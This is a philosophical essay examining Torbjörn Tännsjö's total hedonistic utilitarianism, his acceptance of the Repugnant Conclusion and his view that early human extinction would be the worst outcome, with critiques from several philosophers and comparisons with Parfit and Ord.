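# What Torbjörn Tännsjö's total hedonistic utilitarianism implies for existential risk and the long-term future

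## The total view and why Tännsjö accepts the Repugnant Conclusion

Torbjörn Tännsjö (born 1946) is a Swedish moral philosopher at Stockholm University. He defends hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative would have produced a larger sum of happiness minus unhappiness. He infers that the early extinction of humanity would be the worst of evils. This inference depends on a claim about the value of populations that many other philosophers find very hard to believe.

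### Hedons, totals and two worlds

Hedonism about well-being is the view that only happiness is good in itself and only unhappiness is bad in itself. In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, Tännsjö (2020) assumes that we can in principle measure happiness in equal units, which he calls hedons, and add them up over a life. A life that sums to more than zero hedons is worth living. The happiness of nonhuman beings counts too. Tännsjö (2002) remarked in *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* that a hedonistic utilitarian may have to prefer a world of many animals with lives just worth living to a world of fewer, very happy people.

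Hedonistic utilitarianism is a total view, which means it ranks populations by a sum of well-being, so that adding a good life makes the world better. Utilitarians use an unweighted sum, while prioritarians weight it so that a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit showed that such theories imply what he named the Repugnant Conclusion, which he could not accept. For any population of at least ten billion people, all with excellent lives, some much larger imaginable population would be better, if other things are equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living. The small, very happy population is the A world and the huge one is the Z world.

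Suppose each of the ten billion people in A has a life worth +1,000 hedons, for a total of 10^10 × 10^3 = 10^13 hedons. If each life in Z is worth +1 hedon, any Z world with more than 10^13 inhabitants, a thousand times the population of A, contains more happiness and is therefore better. Happier lives in A only raise the number required. For any level h in A and any positive level e in Z, however small, a Z population larger than 10^10 × h/e is enough.

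Tännsjö takes "better" to guide action, so in his view someone who could bring about exactly one of two worlds, without killing the innocent, breaking promises or violating some other constraint, ought to bring about the better one. Tännsjö, Gustaf Arrhenius and Jesper Ryberg observe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Repugnant Conclusion* that the problem of the Repugnant Conclusion arises for anyone, utilitarian or not, who thinks welfare matters at least when all else is equal.

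### From A to Z by improvements

Tännsjö accepts the Repugnant Conclusion mainly because of an argument he published in 2002 and restated in 2020. He built the argument from material in Parfit's book, but the book lacks its first step, and Parfit never offers it there as a defence of the conclusion.

The argument starts from A. In the opening step everyone in A becomes happier, and a large number of new people come into existence with lives that are worth living, though less happy than the others. The next step levels out the difference. The better-off lose something, the equally numerous worse-off gain more than the better-off lose, and all of them end at the same level. In the same step as many new people again come into existence, at a lower but still positive level. Then the levelling and the addition repeat. Figures chosen for illustration show how the level falls while the sum climbs:

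| Stage | People carried over | New people | Total hedons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 1,000 | none | 10.0 trillion |
| B | 10 billion at 1,001 | 10 billion at 500 | 15.0 trillion |
| C | 20 billion at 760 | 20 billion at 300 | 21.2 trillion |
| D | 40 billion at 540 | 40 billion at 200 | 29.6 trillion |

Between B and C, the better-off lose 241 hedons each and the worse-off gain 260 each. Each levelling leaves everyone with more than half the welfare the better-off had before it, so going from 1,000 hedons to about 1 takes at least ten rounds. Doubling a population of ten billion ten times gives 10.24 trillion people, just over the threshold found by simply adding up welfare.

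Tännsjö defends each step by asking who could complain about it. In the first step, the original people gain and the newcomers are glad to exist. In each later step, the people who exist either way gain more in total than they lose. An egalitarian may object that each group of newcomers brings a new inequality. Tännsjö replies that these people would otherwise not have existed, so they have no grievance about being worse off than others.

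Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, reached the same result with only two comparisons. His A world has one million people at welfare level 100. In A+ the same million are at 101, and 99 million others live at level 1. In Z all 100 million are at level 3. The totals are 100, 200 and 300 million. Three principles carry the argument, and a critic must deny at least one of them:

- *Benign addition*: a world becomes better if everyone in it gains and new people with worthwhile lives join them. This places A+ above A.
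- *Non-anti-egalitarianism*: of two worlds with the same people, the one with the higher total, the higher average and the more equal distribution is better. This places Z above A+.
- *Transitivity*: if Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.

Benign addition attracts the most opposition. Huemer defends it by arguing that even a philosopher who ignores merely possible people must accept it, since the original million gain. He is right, but such a philosopher can still resist the conclusion by giving up transitivity. Someone who compares two worlds by adding up the gains and losses of only the people who exist in both will rank A+ above A and Z above A+. But when they compare A with Z directly, the only people in both worlds are the original million, who fall from 100 to 3, so they rank A above Z and their ranking is circular.

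Without transitivity, preferences can be circular, and someone with circular preferences would pay a little to exchange A for A+, a little more to exchange A+ for Z, and more again to return to A, without end. It is also not clear that giving up transitivity helps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrhenius has rebuilt this kind of argument in terms of what one ought to choose, without appealing to transitivity, and in the resulting situation every available option is forbidden. Tännsjö has a different reason for keeping transitivity. He thinks that one state of affairs is better than another because each contains a definite amount of value and the first contains more. This reason will not persuade a critic who doubts that value comes in definite amounts, so the case against circular rankings is stronger without it.

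### Discrediting the contrary intuition

Most people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion do so because it seems plainly false to them. Tännsjö accepts moral intuitions as evidence, but only if they survive what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, in which we learn as much as we can about where they come from. An intuition that fails this test may disappear, or it may persist but no longer count as evidence, just as a stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows optics.

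One suspect source of the intuition against Z is the question of where we would like to live. Everyone would choose A, but that does not settle which world is better. Tännsjö adds that anyone who insists on the question should consider the likelihood of existing at all, which is far lower if A comes about. He had proposed a probability distribution for this choice, and two colleagues, Ragnar Francén and Niklas Juth, objected that it was arbitrary. They have a point. If each of N possible inhabitants of Z has an equal chance of being among A's ten billion, choosing A offers an expected 10^13/N hedons, against 1 for Z. Z becomes the better choice when N exceeds 10^13, which is exactly when the total view starts to favour Z, so the test repeats the theory and adds no independent support. Tännsjö's point that a preference for living in A is irrelevant still holds without the test.

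The intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion may also be unreliable because it involves very large numbers. John Broome, an Oxford philosopher, has argued that nobody has an intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people, and Tännsjö agrees. Huemer adds that people are poor at compounding small quantities. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. People may similarly underestimate the total when a tiny surplus of welfare is multiplied by a vast population. Parfit (2016) replied that we need not picture such numbers to understand the belief that *no* number of barely good lives would be better. His reply shows that the belief is intelligible, but does not settle whether the faculty that produces it is sensitive to numbers at all. On that question, Mogensen (2022), in *Against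 Large Number Scepticism*, finds both Broome's and Huemer's arguments unconvincing.

Tännsjö's third and most contentious suggestion is that we may overrate our own lives, and that a life in Z would be much like an ordinary one, with ups and downs that add up to about +1. He also proposes thinking of A as a happy ending for humanity and of Z as humanity's long continuation.

Tännsjö thinks that debunking the intuition that A is better than Z removes an obstacle to accepting the Repugnant Conclusion but does not directly support it. People who lose that intuition do not automatically come to feel that Z is better, and he thinks that anyone who does report feeling this has probably derived it from a theory, which deprives it of evidential value. The positive case has to come from the stepwise argument and from the failings of rival theories.

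### Ten billion whales

The 2020 paper adds a requirement that Tännsjö calls the principle of unrestricted instantiation. If the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant as such, it should seem repugnant however we fill in the details of the two worlds. A reaction that depends on some special feature of an example may have nothing to do with the size of the population, and that feature deserves its own discussion.

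In Tännsjö's main example, the A world contains ten billion blue whales. Each whale feeds on krill for eighty years, is never hungry, worried or wholly unconscious, and accumulates about +1,000 hedons. The Z world contains billions upon billions of ordinary people. They sleep for a third of their lives and spend another third depressed by anxiety, unrequited love, bereavement and fear of the future. They are quite happy for the remaining third, and each life totals +1 hedon. Tännsjö doubts that anyone will find it repugnant to rank the Z world above the A world.

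The example is aimed at Parfit's picture of Z as a world of "muzak and potatoes", from which the best things in life have gone. Tännsjö replies that this is a complaint about lost quality. The best things might be missing from both worlds, or present in both, but the people of Z might have to work so hard for them that they have little happiness left over.

The whale case is not a clean test of intuition. Someone who thinks that knowledge, love or achievement make a life good in their own right will not agree that a whale's life is worth +1,000 and a human life +1. That person may side with the humans without accepting that greater numbers can outweigh higher well-being. Tännsjö invites such readers to restate the example using their own theory of well-being, but the whales may then no longer qualify for the A world. He considers a different worry, that readers may be prejudiced against animals,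 and replies that whales arouse strong sympathy.

Another of his examples avoids the problem. In it, the people of A live just as the people of Z do, but for many hundreds of years, while in Z one generation succeeds another. The moments are alike in both worlds and only their distribution over people differs, so it is much harder to feel a preference for A. But lives of many hundreds of years are too short for the comparison. If eighty years yield +1, eight hundred years yield +10, and a life worth +1,000 would have to last 80,000 years.

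Tännsjö also grants that the Repugnant Conclusion is false if there is even one possible A world that no Z world surpasses. Harmless instances of the conclusion therefore cannot show that it is true, though they can show that it is not repugnant in general.

### Average, critical-level and weighted theories

The obvious alternative to the total view is to rank worlds by average happiness. Tännsjö (2021), in *Who Cares?*, dismisses this with an argument of Parfit's. If everyone alive is in torment at −100, adding a million people at −99 raises the average, so the theory implies that adding these wretched lives is an improvement.

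Critical-level theories subtract a fixed amount from the value of each life before adding them up. With a critical level of +7, a life at +6 contributes −1 to the value of the world, although the person living it is glad to be alive. This blocks the Repugnant Conclusion, because adding people to the Z world now makes it worse. It also means that creating one person in agony can be better than creating many people with decent lives. A tortured life at −1,000 contributes −1,007, while 1,008 lives at +6 together contribute −1,008. Arrhenius named this kind of result the "sadistic" conclusion. Another version of the theory counts lives between 0 and +7 as neutral, but then ten billion people at +1 are as good as ten billion at +6, and Tännsjö finds the second world clearly better.

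A critic might accuse Tännsjö of a double standard, since he explains away the intuition that counts against his own theory but relies on those that count against its rivals. A partial answer is that the sadistic result appears with about a thousand lives, a number people can easily imagine, whereas the Repugnant Conclusion in his example needs more than ten trillion.

Total views also imply Arrhenius's "very repugnant conclusion", that Z with any number of terrible lives added is still better than A if it contains enough barely good lives. For example, ten billion lives at −1,000 together with more than 2 × 10^13 lives at +1 outrank the A world. Tännsjö again responds by varying the case. If the terrible lives are very long and only slightly bad at any given time, he says, nothing new seems repugnant. If intense suffering at a moment troubles us, we can give it extra weight in the sum.

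Tännsjö points out, however, that prioritarianism does not avoid the original conclusion by giving extra weight to the worse off. Suppose, for illustration, that the moral value of a life is the square root of its hedons. A life at +1,000 then counts for about 32 and a life at +1 counts for 1, so Z outranks A with about 320 billion people, rather than the ten trillion that the plain sum required. A prioritarian who weights whole lives in this way therefore reaches the Repugnant Conclusion at a smaller population than a utilitarian does.

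There is fairly wide agreement on a weaker claim, that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) makes this claim but neither endorses nor opposes the conclusion itself. Its 29 signatories include Tännsjö, Broome, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill.

### Petersen's critique

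Thomas Søbirk Petersen's *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) is the most detailed published attack on Tännsjö's debunking strategy, though it predates the whale example. Petersen finds two arguments in Tännsjö's earlier writings. The first is that lives in Z do not differ from those of privileged people in rich countries, so Z is not repugnant. The second is that if our lives are like those in Z, we cannot imagine a life in A, so we cannot compare the two worlds or call the total view's ranking repugnant.

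Petersen, following Nils Holtug and Arrhenius, objects that the first argument wrongly compares Z with our own lives, when the Repugnant Conclusion compares Z with A. Arrhenius had supposed that people today do have barely good lives, and asked whether it would be better to multiply their number or to make the existing people very happy. He thought the second option was obviously better, but Petersen does not. He compares giving one's elderly father a drug that brings fifty more years of great happiness with having a child who will live an ordinary privileged life, and finds it far from obvious that giving the drug is better.

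Petersen objects more strongly to the claim about privileged lives. He imagines a well-off person who loses an arm, gives up golf and tennis, and gets much less from chess and darts. If that person's life had been just above zero, the loss should push it below, yet few people would say that it is no longer worth living. Tännsjö had answered that disabled people he met reported lives no worse than before. Petersen accepts that many adapt, but not that all do. He had taught philosophy at a day centre for mentally ill people, and those he spoke to described their lives as significantly worse than before the illness but still worth living.

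A further objection is that "barely worth living" is ambiguous. It may describe each day, in which case a long life can add up to a good deal, or it may describe the lifetime total. On the lifetime reading, a life could be neutral except for one pleasant moment. Petersen calls this a "beep-life", and no privileged person's life resembles it. He replies to the second argument that philosophers regularly test principles on cases that are merely logically possible, so failing to imagine a case does not prevent us from comparing it with others.

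The 2020 paper does not mention Petersen, but it answers several of his objections. It now makes the right comparison, setting the whales and the long-lived people directly beside a Z population. These examples also help the reader picture a life in A, so Tännsjö no longer needs to say that the two worlds cannot be compared, although he still admits he finds such lives hard to imagine. The beep-life example is also much weaker, because under unrestricted instantiation the intuition has to hold in every case, so one case in which Z looks bad proves little. The stepwise argument, which Petersen does not discuss, makes no assumption about where ordinary lives fall on the scale.

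The claim about privileged lives remains unanswered. In 2020 Tännsjö qualifies it with a "perhaps", and then builds it into the whale example by stipulating that people who are quite happy for a third of their lives are at +1. He can stipulate this, but a reader who shares Petersen's view of the man with one arm will think such lives are worth much more than that, and will picture a far better Z world than the one in the arithmetic. That reader can prefer the people to the whales and still find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant.

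## Why Tännsjö holds that early extinction would be the worst outcome

Tännsjö's argument has two main premises: that most future lives will contain more happiness than unhappiness, and that the happiness of people who may never exist counts as much as anyone else's. If both are true, an early end to humanity would mean losing all the happiness that later generations would have had. In *Who Cares?*, Tännsjö applies this reasoning to global heating and adds that many of his arguments also hold for other threats, such as nuclear war and artificial intelligence. In *Précis av Från despoti till demokrati* (2025), a summary of his book on world government, he writes that the sun will stop serving us in about a billion years, that the longer we last until then the better, and that having to leave at once would be the ultimate evil.

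For a hedonistic utilitarian, a long future with more misery than happiness would be worse than extinction, so extinction is the worst outcome only if future lives will mostly be good. Tännsjö thinks they will be, because evolution favours creatures who are on the whole happy to be alive, but he admits that this is speculative.

Tännsjö (1997) had already discussed extinction in *Doom soon?*, a review of *The End of the World* by the philosopher John Leslie. Leslie had complained that scores of professional philosophers see no moral call to keep humanity in existence. Tännsjö sympathised with the book's main thrust, but he was not convinced by the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that humanity will probably end soon. He also thought Leslie had neglected the Repugnant Conclusion.

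In 2021 he went further and said that it is extremely difficult, and in his opinion impossible, to reject the Repugnant Conclusion without also concluding that extinction does not matter. Taken literally, this is too strong, because on a critical-level theory with a threshold of +7, losing a future full of lives at +50 would still be a great evil. Tännsjö can object that such theories imply the sadistic conclusion. He can also object that they would favour extinction if ordinary lives are worth as little as he suspects, since each further life at +1 would subtract six from the value of the world.

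### A happy ending or a long continuation

Tännsjö links the Repugnant Conclusion to extinction by picturing A as a happy ending and Z as a long continuation. The human population will soon reach ten billion, the size of the A world. In A, these people live extremely well, use up all available resources and have no successors. In Z, people conserve resources and live poorer lives that are still worth living, and humanity continues for millions of years.

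He does not calculate how long the continuation would have to last, but the figures in his whale example can illustrate this. Suppose each life in the happy ending is worth +1,000 hedons, each life in the continuation is worth +1, and every generation consists of ten billion people who live for 80 years. The happy ending is then worth 10 trillion hedons, and each generation of the continuation adds 10 billion.

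| Length of the continuation | Generations | Total hedons | Compared with the happy ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 1 | 10 billion | one thousandth |
| 80,000 years | 1,000 | 10 trillion | equal |
| 1 million years | 12,500 | 125 trillion | 12.5 times |
| 1 billion years | 12.5 million | 125,000 trillion | 12,500 times |

If ordinary lives were worth +10, the continuation would catch up after only 8,000 years. If they were worth −1, it never would, because each generation would lower the total.

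Tännsjö reports an intuition that we should choose continuation even if average happiness falls, as long as the total increases. He had used the same comparison in a 2015 essay that the news site Vox commissioned and then declined. *Here's the Philosophy Essay Vox Found Too Upsetting to Publish* called the people of the small, happy world selfish for living well and letting nobody succeed them. This charge weakens the example, because people who use up what their successors would have needed seem to behave badly, and the original comparison of A and Z contains no such behaviour. Under Tännsjö's own principle of unrestricted instantiation, such a special feature needs a separate discussion. He concedes a related point, that some people may prefer the continuation because they want the world to be populated, however good or bad the lives in it.

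### The case against actualism

Tännsjö distinguishes pessimists, deep ecologists and actualists among those who are indifferent to extinction. Deep ecologists value the variety of species. He answers that only the experiences of sentient beings matter in themselves, so being the last member of his species would not in itself make his death worse.

Actualism is the more serious challenge because it holds that only people who exist at some time matter morally, so we wrong nobody by not creating them. If we create someone whose life is miserable, however, we do wrong that person, who has a complaint. Actualists add that there will be a last generation whatever we do, and that we should make its end as painless as possible. But they think it does not matter when the end comes, because nobody will be left afterwards to object.

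Tännsjö recalls that the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright used this argument against him and called human extinction "en pipa snus", a trifle. The Rotman Institute of Philosophy quotes a passage in which von Wright uses the same phrase but argues instead that, from a cosmic perspective, it is unimportant whether humanity ends in a few millennia or a few hundred thousand years. Refuting actualism does not rebut this second argument.

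One of Tännsjö's objections to actualism is that it implies Adam and Eve could have blamelessly remained childless, even if billions of happy people would otherwise have lived. In 2021 he admitted that this example assumes what it is meant to prove. In *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism*, Tännsjö (2019) gives a more elaborate case, in which someone must conceive one of two children. One child would have a life just worth living and would be the last individual in the universe. The other would be very happy and would have happy descendants for many generations. This long succession will come about unless the parent acts to prevent it. An actualist must allow the parent to choose the last child, who is glad enough to exist and has no complaint. Tännsjö finds this absurd, and he thinks total utilitarianism best explains why.

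The case counts against actualism, but it supports the total view less than he suggests. The second child is happier than the first, so anyone who thinks that we should create the happier of two possible children will agree with him, whatever they think about the descendants. A cleaner test would make the two children equally happy, so that they differed only in whether they had descendants. Many people would probably still choose the child with descendants, but their choice could no longer rest on the first child's poor life. Average and critical-level theories also favour the long succession if its members are happy enough.

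The same limit applies to what Tännsjö calls a strong argument against actualism. He objects that actualism permits us to create a population with lives barely worth living when we could have created a different population of the same size with terrific lives. In the 2015 essay he imagines a choice between having a baby at 15, with little money and poor schools, and having a different baby at 35 who would be much better off. He says we ought to wait, although the first baby would have no complaint. These examples show that the welfare of possible people matters when their number is fixed. Extinction changes the number, and a critic can consistently hold that we should make future people happy but not that there should be more of them.

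Tännsjö's last objection is that actualism makes what is right depend on what one actually does. Suppose that I can only create A or create B, and that both would be equally unhappy:

- If I create A, then A exists and suffers. B is merely possible and does not count, so I acted wrongly and should have created B.
- If I create B, then B exists and suffers. A does not count, so I acted wrongly and should have created A.

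Whichever I do, I should have done the other. Parfit called a case of this kind a contradiction. Tännsjö thinks this overstates the problem, since the two verdicts are never both true, but he still considers it a difficult paradox.

We could escape this problem without accepting his view of extinction by counting the misery of possible people while still ignoring their happiness. Creating A and creating B would then be equally bad whichever we did, and ending humanity would remain permissible. The Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström took a similar position in 1978, writing (as translated by Knutsson 2016) that it makes no great difference whether 10 or 100 completely happy generations follow us, but a substantial difference whether 10 or 100 unhappy ones do. Against this view, Tännsjö has to rely on the judgement that happy lives are worth adding for their own sake.

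### Ord and the loss of potential

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord agrees with Tännsjö that extinction would be a catastrophe. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord compares the actualist argument to Epicurus's claim that death cannot be bad for us because we are not there to experience it. Ord replies that if he stepped into traffic and died, his life would be shorter and therefore worse, and that extinction would make humanity's life shorter and worse in the same way. Tännsjö objects that the comparison works only if we value the human species as such, which he doubts Ord does, or if we already accept a total view.

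Ord also describes our task as preserving humanity's vast potential, so that our descendants can realise one of the best futures open to us. Tännsjö considers whether this potential could explain why extinction is bad without a total view. He answers that the badness of extinction depends on what *would* have happened if we had survived, not on what *could* have happened. If humanity could have flourished for a billion years but would in fact have lived miserably for a century and then died out, its unrealised potential would not make its extinction a loss.

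This is a convincing account of how bad an extinction was, but it is less useful to someone who has to decide what to do now without knowing what would happen. That person has to weigh each possible future by its probability, which brings potential back into the calculation as a set of probabilities. Ord can also say that keeping good futures open lets later generations choose among them. The disagreement is then about how likely those generations are to choose well.

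### How many people there should be

Tännsjö concludes from the same reasoning that at each moment there should be as many of us as possible without endangering our continued presence into an indefinite future. On a total view, we should maximise total happiness rather than the number of people, but he thinks the two goals largely coincide. This is because ordinary people are only moderately happy, with their heads "just above the water", so a large sum of happiness requires many beings and a very long time.

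Tännsjö believes the earth can sustain at least ten billion people if we leave fossil carbon in the ground. If we cannot, he says, there are already far too many of us. He also rejects shaming parents on environmental grounds, because their children's happy lives are the reason to stop global heating.

The condition that growth must not endanger humanity's survival matters far more than the call for more people. On the illustrative figures above, doubling the size of one generation would add 10 billion hedons. If humanity otherwise had a billion years ahead of it, an added extinction risk of one in 12.5 million would cancel that gain. A total utilitarian who accepts these figures should be extremely cautious about population growth.

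In the 2015 essay, Tännsjö put more weight on the number of people and argued that having children is a moral duty, within limits set by the environment and our ability to care for them. Vox's editors feared that readers would take the essay as an attack on abortion rights and birth control. A critic at the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money objected in *The “Repugnant Conclusion” Is Aptly Described* that Tännsjö had ignored the burdens of pregnancy and childcare, which fall mostly on women. A utilitarian has to subtract those burdens, which the essay does not discuss, from the happiness a child brings.

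### Why states cannot agree

Governments do little given how much is at stake. Tännsjö suspects that some politicians secretly think extinction unimportant, but his main explanation is the tragedy of the commons, a term from the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968). Every country benefits from a stable climate whether or not it helps preserve it. A single country's emissions make no noticeable difference to its own living conditions, and cutting them is expensive. Each government therefore does best for its citizens by continuing to emit, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all stopped. Politicians who put the globe before their own voters will also lose power.

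The COVID-19 pandemic was different, he argues, because each government could protect its own population by acting alone. That is why states accepted drastic sacrifices to fight the virus but will not accept them to fight global heating.

An anonymous reviewer of *Who Cares?* objected that the United States might gain enough from a stable climate to pay for the whole solution itself, even if other countries enjoyed most of the benefit for free. Tännsjö grants that this makes sense in theory. In practice, he says, the Americans would have to buy and close fossil-fuel companies in China, Saudi Arabia and elsewhere, and then police the agreements with surveillance and sanctions, which would come close to conquering the world. He thus concedes that the structure of the problem does not make a solution impossible. The obstacle is enforcement, which he wants a world state to provide.

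### Despotism first, democracy later

Tännsjö long hoped that a global democracy would provide this enforcement. In *Global Democracy* (2008) he proposed building up a parliamentary assembly in the United Nations while states gradually handed over military forces to the Security Council. By 2019 he considered the plan naive. States are reluctant to give up their armies until they see others doing so, and the process might take centuries. He now puts world government before democracy. In his view, that government will have to be despotic at first, and the struggle to make it democratic will come afterwards.

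In the 2019 paper he imagines a coup by the Security Council. The idea came to him in 2018, when the Council's members met at a country house in Sweden and struck him as ordinary people. If a sudden disaster, such as the collapse of glaciers in West Antarctica, made the danger obvious, they might agree to take power. They would need popular support and governments that did not use their vetoes. No country could then secede, and the new rulers would seek legitimacy by offering people a say. A slower disaster would be less favourable, because rich countries would probably close their borders and the conflict between national interests would deepen.

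Tännsjö does not resolve a difficulty in this scenario. The Council's members have power only because their governments give it to them, and the plan requires those governments to stand aside. If national interest prevents governments from signing a climate treaty, it should also prevent them from giving up their sovereignty.

Tännsjö would impose heavy sacrifices on the present generation to save humanity, even if humanity gained only some thousands of years. For example, if the rescue deprived each of ten billion people of 100 hedons, later generations at +1 hedon per person would make up the loss in 8,000 years.

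If no world state emerges in time, Tännsjö offers what he calls a nastier proposal. Suppose runaway heating has left only one habitable country, which has closed its borders, and everyone will die if it lets in the refugees outside. Hardin called such reasoning "lifeboat ethics" and used it to argue that rich countries should not relieve famine in poor ones. Tännsjö thinks Hardin's application rested on mistaken ideas about population growth, but that the reasoning would be sound here. The survivors may keep the borders closed if this lets them sustain humanity until they can make the planet habitable again. Their motive would probably be selfish, but a total view would justify the act for the same reason that Parfit thought a nuclear war that kills everyone would be far worse than one that kills 99 per cent.

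### Objections to the rescue plan

In February 2025 the Swedish journal *Filosofisk tidskrift* published a symposium on *Från despoti till demokrati*, the Swedish edition of Tännsjö's *From Despotism to Democracy*. The contributors were Bergström, the philosopher Emil Andersson and the political theorist Eva Erman. In his reply, *Svar till mina kommentatorer*, Tännsjö (2025) remarks that none of them challenged his chapter on why extinction matters. He doubts that they all agree with it and suspects Bergström of unstated pessimism.

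Andersson comes closest to discussing the underlying ethics. Tännsjö had argued that a world government could rely on an overlap between theories of justice. Utilitarians favour giving to the poor because money does more good for them than for the rich, and followers of the philosopher John Rawls favour it because they give priority to the worst off. Andersson objects that the overlap disappears once future generations are considered. A utilitarian should want us to invest resources instead of consuming them, so that more and happier people can live later. The suffering of today's worst off would then be easy to justify, even if those who benefited were better off than they are. Rawls requires each generation to save only its fair share towards maintaining just institutions.

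Tännsjö replies that he finds it hard to see how we could do more for future happiness than ensure that sentient beings exist. He grants that the theories can diverge in abstract examples. In practice, he thinks both imply that we should make the transition from fossil fuels as easy as possible for the worst off, partly because it will fail without public support. We can also pass some of the costs on to later generations, who will owe us their existence and will probably live at least as well as we do.

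The point about public support is good, but the rest of the reply does not answer the objection. We can never finish ensuring that sentient beings exist, because some risk will always remain and we can always spend more on reducing it. With a billion years at stake and the figures used above, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth 125 billion hedons, more than twelve generations produce in total. A consistent total utilitarian would therefore keep finding reasons to take resources from the present poor, unless taking them made the effort to prevent extinction less likely to succeed.

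Erman and Bergström doubt that a despotism would rescue anyone. Erman observes that despots have rarely or never had the common good in mind when they seized power, and that concentrated power tends to bring corruption and war when the ruler dies or falls. She thinks a federation of strong democratic states is both more likely and more attractive. Bergström asks why the ruling elite would try to solve the problem if the solution harmed its interests. He adds that rulers who applied Tännsjö's utilitarianism and concluded that the future would be terrible might decide to exterminate humanity to prevent the suffering. Tännsjö's theory does allow this, because under it survival is valuable only for the happiness it brings.

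Tännsjö answers that people have lived under despotisms of varying quality for almost all of history. He hopes that those who unite to save humanity will at least begin by doing their best, and he cites the American founders as a precedent. The example supports Erman's position better than his, because the founders created a federation and divided its powers. Tännsjö does not rule out her federation, but he doubts that the great powers could coordinate, and mentions Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

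Andersson also asks why we should hope for a despotism if it is no more likely than the alternatives. Tännsjö answers that a small group of conspirators can coordinate more easily than states, and that individuals, unlike governments, are free to act for the good of everyone.

Some people would reject despotism even if it prevented extinction. The philosopher Åsa Wikforss told Tännsjö in a public debate, perhaps jokingly, that she would rather be dead than live under despotism. He replies that anyone who prefers extinction to a period of despotism must think very poorly of human life, since most people who have ever lived had despotic rulers.

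His most damaging concession is that trying to set up a world despotism could itself trigger a devastating nuclear war. He says only that we should hope it does not. By his own theory, the attempt is justified only if it makes extinction less likely overall, and he does not estimate the risk of extinction with or without it. In one example he assumes a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, which makes war more likely than not within a decade. But this is an assumption, and such a war might leave survivors, so we cannot use the figure to judge whether the attempt would be safer than waiting.

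## How Parfit, Bostrom, and Greaves and MacAskill value the future

Tännsjö holds that a nuclear war that leaves survivors is far less bad than one that kills everyone. Derek Parfit made the same judgement but rejected the total view that Tännsjö uses to explain it. Nick Bostrom later quantified the loss from extinction. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that our most important decisions should depend mainly on their effects on the far future, even if the total view is false.

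### Parfit's three outcomes

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He writes that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and people could live on earth for another billion years or more. He compares this whole possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed.

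On the earlier figures for a population of ten billion, the first war kills 9.9 billion people. If the population then took a thousand years to recover, at most another 125 billion lives would be missing. The second war also prevents 12.5 million later generations, or 1.25 × 10^17 lives, which is almost a million times as many. This comparison assumes that the survivors of the first war could rebuild. If they could not, the first war would already have caused most of the loss.

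In *Who Cares?*, Tännsjö calls Parfit's reasoning sound but complains that Parfit gives no moral rationale for it. He says it needs a total view, preferably a utilitarian one. The complaint is unfair, because Parfit describes two groups who would agree with him for different reasons. Classical utilitarians would point to the lost sum of happiness. Others think the mere sum has little value, but that extinction would cut short the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. The second group can regret extinction as deeply as Tännsjö does and still deny that a Z world is better than an A world.

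Tännsjö has a stronger case about the size of the loss. Judging the second difference to be *very much* greater requires a theory on which the value of the future keeps growing as generations are added. An average theory doesn't meet this requirement, since losing generations about as happy as ours leaves the average unchanged, but a theory that adds up only excellent lives would. Parfit therefore needs to add up the value of at least the best lives, and his difficulty was to explain why the sum should exclude lives that are barely worth living.

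### Superior value and imprecision

His first answer was that the best things in life have a superior kind of value. As we move from A towards Z, muzak eventually replaces Mozart, and on this view no number of extra people can make up for the loss. Philosophers call such a ranking lexical because it works like alphabetical order, in which a difference in the first letter decides which word comes first, whatever letters follow.

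Parfit saw the weakness of this view. In a passage quoted in Tännsjö's 2020 paper, he observes that Haydn's music is very good, though not as good as Mozart's, that other music is not far below Haydn's, and so on down a fairly smooth scale. It is hard to believe that the best music is worth more than *any* amount of music that is nearly as good. But Parfit concedes that unless we can defend that belief, enough lesser goods could outweigh any loss of quality.

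Tännsjö would accept the concession and give higher pleasures a greater but finite weight. The Repugnant Conclusion then still follows, though Z may need more people. He also finds Parfit's lexical view hard to reconcile with Parfit's sympathy for prioritarianism, which gives less weight to benefits for people who are already well off. The two ideas are not strictly inconsistent, since one concerns what people enjoy and the other how well off they are, but the lexical view counts in favour of A and prioritarianism counts in favour of Z.

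Parfit also considered a Z world in which each person has one of the best experiences once in their life and the rest of that life is muzak and potatoes. He found it "less repugnant" to rank this world above A, but still found it hard to believe that this world would be better. Tännsjö thinks Parfit should have said that the ranking was not repugnant at all.

In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), Parfit defended a form of superiority by arguing that many comparisons of value are imprecise. Suppose the judges of a literary prize think that neither a novelist nor a poet is better than the other. If the two were exactly equal, a second, slightly better poet would have to be better than the novelist. The judges can reasonably deny this, because poets and novelists cannot be compared that precisely. The first poet is then no worse than the novelist, and the novelist is no worse than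 the second poet, but the first poet is worse than the second. Similarly, each world on the path from A to Z may be no worse than the one before it, although Z is worse than A.

This answers an argument that proceeds by small losses of quality. Tännsjö's stepwise argument is harder to resist, because he claims that each world is definitely *better* than the last. Someone who relies on imprecision has to deny this for at least one step.

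Imprecision also limits what Parfit can say about extinction. If humanity's future would contain a great deal of what is best in life, losing it would be terrible on both his view and Tännsjö's. But if that future consisted of millions of years of lives barely worth living, Parfit would have no clear reason to call its loss the worst of evils.

### Bostrom's astronomical numbers

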